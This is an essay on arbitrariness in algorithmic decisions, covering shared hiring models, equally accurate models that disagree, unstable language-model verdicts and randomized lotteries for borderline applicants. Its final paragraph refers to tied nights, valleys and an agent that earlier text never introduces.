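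They give a similar answer to the complaint that employers should treat like cases alike. People are alike only relative to some purpose. If an algorithm is supposed to find good widget makers, and it selects Jane but rejects the equally skilled Joe, it has done its job badly, which is again the employer's problem.

This seems too quick, because Joe can claim that the employer owes him some care, not an efficient business. A rejection hurts him, and a method that achieves nothing can't justify the hurt. Creel and Hellman could reply that he had no right to the job. That reply is good for a small firm and weaker for the only hospital in town. It doesn't help a county at all, since public bodies have duties to the people they serve and courts can enforce those duties. Creel and Hellman accept that special duties can make arbitrariness matter, as in criminal justice.

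### When everyone uses the same model

Creel and Hellman reach a different conclusion when many employers use the same model. Suppose the few Williams College graduates in its training data happened to be poor employees, and it learned to reject everyone from Williams. A good candidate from Williams loses one job if a single employer uses the model, but she may not find work in her field if nearly all of them do. They argue that excluding someone from so many jobs needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule can't provide. Even an accurate rule may not be justified enough if it only helps companies meet their own aims.

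Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 30% of them. If the errors are independent, all five employers will reject about 24 of these people (0.3⁵ × 10,000).

| Wrongly rejected by | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| No employer | 1,681 | 7,000 |
| One to four employers | 8,295 | 0 |
| All five employers | 24 | 3,000 |

Each employer makes 3,000 mistakes in either case, so an audit of one employer would not reveal the difference. Far more people avoid wrongful rejection entirely under the shared model. The objection to the shared model therefore depends on the fifth rejection being worse than the first, which seems right for someone who needs one job.

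*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. On average, its models gave 41.8% of applications a negative recommendation, and a person was unlikely to look at those further. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time. Fewer than 2 in 10,000 would have if the recommendations had been independent and each had a 41.8% chance of being negative.

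Some of that 4% may have been unsuited to the jobs they applied for, and the study didn't measure who was qualified. But when the researchers simulated each applicant applying for every position, every applicant got a recommendation from at least one model. The researchers also looked at an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms. The number of applicants rejected by every firm was almost exactly what we would expect if the firms had decided independently.

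### Whether a shared model costs anyone a job

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object that this kind of arithmetic leaves out the number of jobs. If several firms share a ranking and each hires one person, the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on, so a candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by another. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not the firms share a model.

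They also doubt that a shared model would leave the same people out every year, because a decent model responds to new qualifications and experience. Using different models can even make exclusion more persistent. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B gets no job. If both rankings reverse the next year, B still gets no job. If the firms had shared a ranking, reversing it would have changed who was left out.

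The point about numbers is strong for jobs but weaker for loans, because a bank that wrongly turns down one borrower doesn't have to lend to somebody else. If the five employers in the table were banks, 9,976 people would get at least one offer when the banks decided independently, but only 7,000 would when the banks shared a model. The reply about new qualifications doesn't help the Williams graduate, because she can't change where she went to college.

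### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even an employer that wants the most accurate model may not find a single best one. Creel and Hellman imagine 1,000 applicants, ten of them qualified. One model finds every qualified applicant except Juan, and another finds every one except Alice. Each makes one mistake, so accuracy gives the employer no reason to prefer either. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" for cases like this, where equally accurate models make different decisions about individuals. The employer still has to pick a model, and its choice determines whether Juan or Alice gets an interview. If it picks the one that misses Juan, it can truthfully tell him that he scored too low, but it had no first-order reason to pick that model over the other.

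Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how often this happens in medical imaging. For each combination of dataset and model design, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. Statistical tests distinguished only two of the 1,000 models in the main experiments from the best model of their kind. Yet the models disagreed about some patients' images, so those patients' diagnoses could depend on the random starting values. The models disagreed on 1.2% of images with one design for blood cells and on 50% with one for breast ultrasound.

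A developer can estimate how much a decision about one person depends on the choice of model by training many comparable models and counting their answers. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, define a conflict ratio as the share of models that give the less common answer. If 120 models accept someone and 80 reject her, the ratio is 80/200, or 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.5. They argue that the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons, and that this ratio is one way to do so. In their experiments, however, they counted a model as comparable if its accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best. That threshold is generous, because an employer would have a good reason to reject a model that was nine points less accurate.

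Another response is to remove the disagreement. *Reconcile* is an algorithm that repeatedly corrects two models where they conflict, and *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) reports that it quickly makes them almost identical. This helps if the corrections make the models more accurate. But if every employer adopts the reconciled model, anyone it still wrongly rejects will be rejected by all of them.

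### Different models, same mistakes

Employers could try to avoid this by buying from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much variety that provides. They compared pairs of 71 language models on one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. The models are old now, and the last finding suggests that newer ones may share even more errors.

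The researchers then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject. When the researchers limited each firm to one hire, sharing a single model meant that successful applicants got more offers and ended up at firms they liked better, but the firms were less likely to hire the best candidates.

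Models can share many errors and still disagree often, so frequent disagreement doesn't show that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models failed to reach the same final judgement on 39% of résumés. Shared biases are a particular worry. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) points out that discrimination against Black applicants in the United States has varied a lot between employers, so these applicants have had at least some places to apply. That variation could disappear if employers switch to models with the same bias.

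### One model, different answers

A single model may also judge the same case differently from one run to the next. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had four models score the same 572 CVs seven times each. Two were language models, and the other two, JEV and Laya, were decision models, which assign probabilities to a fixed set of answers and don't write text. The table shows how often a run departed from a model's usual verdict on a CV, and how often a CV in the model's usual top five for a job fell out of the top five.

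| Model | Changed verdicts | Changed shortlist places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol's judgement of whether someone fitted a job rarely changed between runs, but almost one in five shortlist places did. The language models' coarse scores often produced ties at the cut-off, so small changes could push someone off the shortlist. This variation also makes unfairness harder to detect. Adding a candidate's gender, ethnicity or origin to a CV changed GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlists no more than running it again did, so an auditor who ran each version of the CV once could mistake noise for bias, or miss a real bias.

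The same thing happens outside hiring. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted 1,131 research records twice under the same conditions. The two runs were about equally accurate but disagreed on 8.3% of the records. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave 500 hard legal disputes to three models that are now old. Each model answered each question 20 times, at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them; the models had only weighed the arguments differently.

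An employer could run the model several times and take a majority vote. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small, older models repeatedly compare pairs of good answers. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against a model's usual choice, and it took a majority vote of 11 runs to match the result of 50 runs 95% of the time. Voting is sensible if the model's usual choice tends to be right, but when the candidates are practically tied, it only ensures that the same one loses every time.

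The coin-toss tests showed that an unstable model doesn't work as a fair lottery either, so an employer that wants to settle close cases by chance should draw lots outside the model.

### A lottery for close cases

Creel and Hellman suggest keeping several good models and choosing one at random for each decision. Alice and Juan would then each have a chance of an interview. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) develops this into a set of procedures for allocating scarce resources, such as jobs, organs or places on a training course.

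They build on Broome's argument for fair lotteries. Broome extended it to unequal claims by giving stronger claims better chances. If three people's claims to one place have strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they should win it with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With more places, the draw is repeated among those who haven't won yet.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that it would be very unfair for someone with a very weak claim to beat someone with a very strong one. Suppose one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a new kidney and another has a 1% chance. A lottery that sometimes gave the kidney to the second patient would be hard to defend. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the strongest candidates and draws lots only among those near the cut-off.

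Suppose 180 people apply for 100 places on a county training course. A model's scores show that 60 are clearly qualified and 40 are clearly below the standard. The other 80 applicants' scores differ by less than the model's typical error. The county admits the 60, rejects the 40, and draws lots among the 80 for the remaining 40 places, so each of them has an even chance.

Now suppose the county runs five such courses on different subjects, and the same people apply to all of them. The 80 borderline applicants get 200 places in total, however the county chooses among them.

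| How the county selects from the 80 | Borderline applicants who never get a place |
|---|---|
| The same ranking for every course | 40 |
| One draw, kept for every course | 40 |
| A fresh draw for each course | 2.5 on average |
| A draw for the first course, then previous losers first | 0 |

A lottery that the county holds only once excludes as many people as the ranking does. A fresh draw for each course is much better because the chance of losing all five is 1 in 32. Giving priority to people who lost earlier draws is better still, but it works only if whoever runs the next course knows who they are. Five separate colleges may have to rely on independent draws. They should check that the draws are independent, because colleges that use the same software, applicant list and random seed could all reject the same people.

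Other procedures use the lottery only where models disagree. In one, Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different random halves of the data. Anyone all 11 models ranked high enough got a place. The rest entered a draw, where each person's chance was proportional to the number of models that had ranked them high enough.

### What a lottery costs

Drawing lots doesn't lower the expected quality of the people admitted if the county can't tell the 80 apart, but it does if their scores contain a little information. Suppose the higher-scoring 40 would each have a 52% chance of finishing the course and the lower-scoring 40 a 48% chance. Taking the higher scorers would give 20.8 expected graduates from those 40 places and a lottery would give 20, so the lottery would lose the county less than one graduate per course on average.

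Jain and colleagues found similarly small losses of accuracy using records of unemployed people in Switzerland. Their models selected the quarter most likely to stay out of work for at least a year, so that help could go to them. With no lottery, only about 63% of those selected did stay out of work that long. Filling half the places by lottery among people near the cut-off lowered this figure by 0.8%. With one type of model, the 11-model procedure filled 32% of places by lottery and lowered the figure by 0.2 percentage points.

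A lottery can improve later decisions. Hedden and Raghavan think the best argument against a shared model is that it may stop employers from learning, because they never find out how rejected applicants would have done. A county that admits borderline applicants by lottery can check whether the higher scorers do better. If they do, it can narrow the lottery next time.

Hedden and Raghavan are less convinced by the argument from fairness. They see no obvious reason why someone with a weaker claim must get a chance, and note that Broome only found the idea plausible. They add that even if the ideal chances for two people were 90% and 10%, choosing the first would be closer to the ideal than tossing a fair coin. That is a good reason to keep the 40 weakest applicants out of an even draw, but it doesn't count against a draw among the 80, whose claims the county can't rank.

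Accountability is a more practical concern. An official who doesn't want to read applications could declare 150 of them tied. A lottery may also make discrimination harder to find than if one ranking directly determined the results. The county can reduce much of these problems by basing the size of the lottery on the model's measured error and recording who was in it and why. An auditor can then check whether the model kept some group out of the draw, which matters more than who won.

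A lottery also has cutoffs. The applicant ranked 60th is certain of a place, while the one ranked 61st has an even chance, though the two may hardly differ. But without a lottery the gap would be larger, because the applicant ranked 100th would be certain of a place and the one ranked 101st would have no chance.

Rejected applicants may still hate the lottery. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites research from 2024 that found a strong aversion to any randomness in automated decisions. Some of this aversion may come from thinking that scores are more precise than they are. If so, the county shouldn't encourage the mistake by giving applicants a meaningless rank. But the aversion still matters, because people may stop applying to a course they don't take seriously. The county should at least explain the lottery before people apply.

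### When to fix a pick and when to draw again

When there are too few places for all the borderline applicants, the county can't give them all the same result. The most it can do to treat like cases alike is to draw lots, which gives them the same chance. It should give them the same result if there is enough for everyone. Suppose anyone with a certain disability is entitled to a benefit, and equally accurate models disagree about two very similar claimants. Drawing lots would be wrong, because the county could pay both. It should settle such doubts by a fixed rule, preferably in the claimant's favour, or have someone look at both cases properly.

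Lotteries are also wrong when a decision depends on a fact about one person that somebody could find out. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend that doctors review the images on which models disagree. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal trials, because a defendant's guilt doesn't depend on how she compares with other defendants. Variety between institutions can't help in some of these cases. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) gives the example of immigration, where a country deliberately has only one decision maker. If its model wrongly rejects an applicant, she can't apply to another decision maker, so she needs an appeal that doesn't use the same model.

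A fixed choice is also better when people have to plan around it. If the clinic has no reason to prefer Tuesdays or Thursdays for vaccinations, it should pick one and stick to it, because parents need to know when to come. This is fair enough as long as the day isn't consistently bad for the same families. If it is, the clinic can publish a timetable that alternates between the two days, which parents can still plan around.

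The county should make a fresh draw each time, or have the competitors take turns, when something is scarce, the same people keep competing for it, and nobody needs to know the result far ahead. The tied nights meet all three conditions. With a fresh draw for each tie, the south would win 20 of the 40 on average. If the loser of each draw wins the next tie, the south wins exactly 20.

Taking turns doesn't really break the rule about treating like cases alike, because after the first night the valleys differ: one has already gone without the bus. The agent can allow for that if it keeps a record of its picks. Separate employers don't have a record of each other's rejections, and it would be risky to give them one. A list of people whom other firms had turned down could help an unlucky applicant, but many employers would use it to turn her down again.
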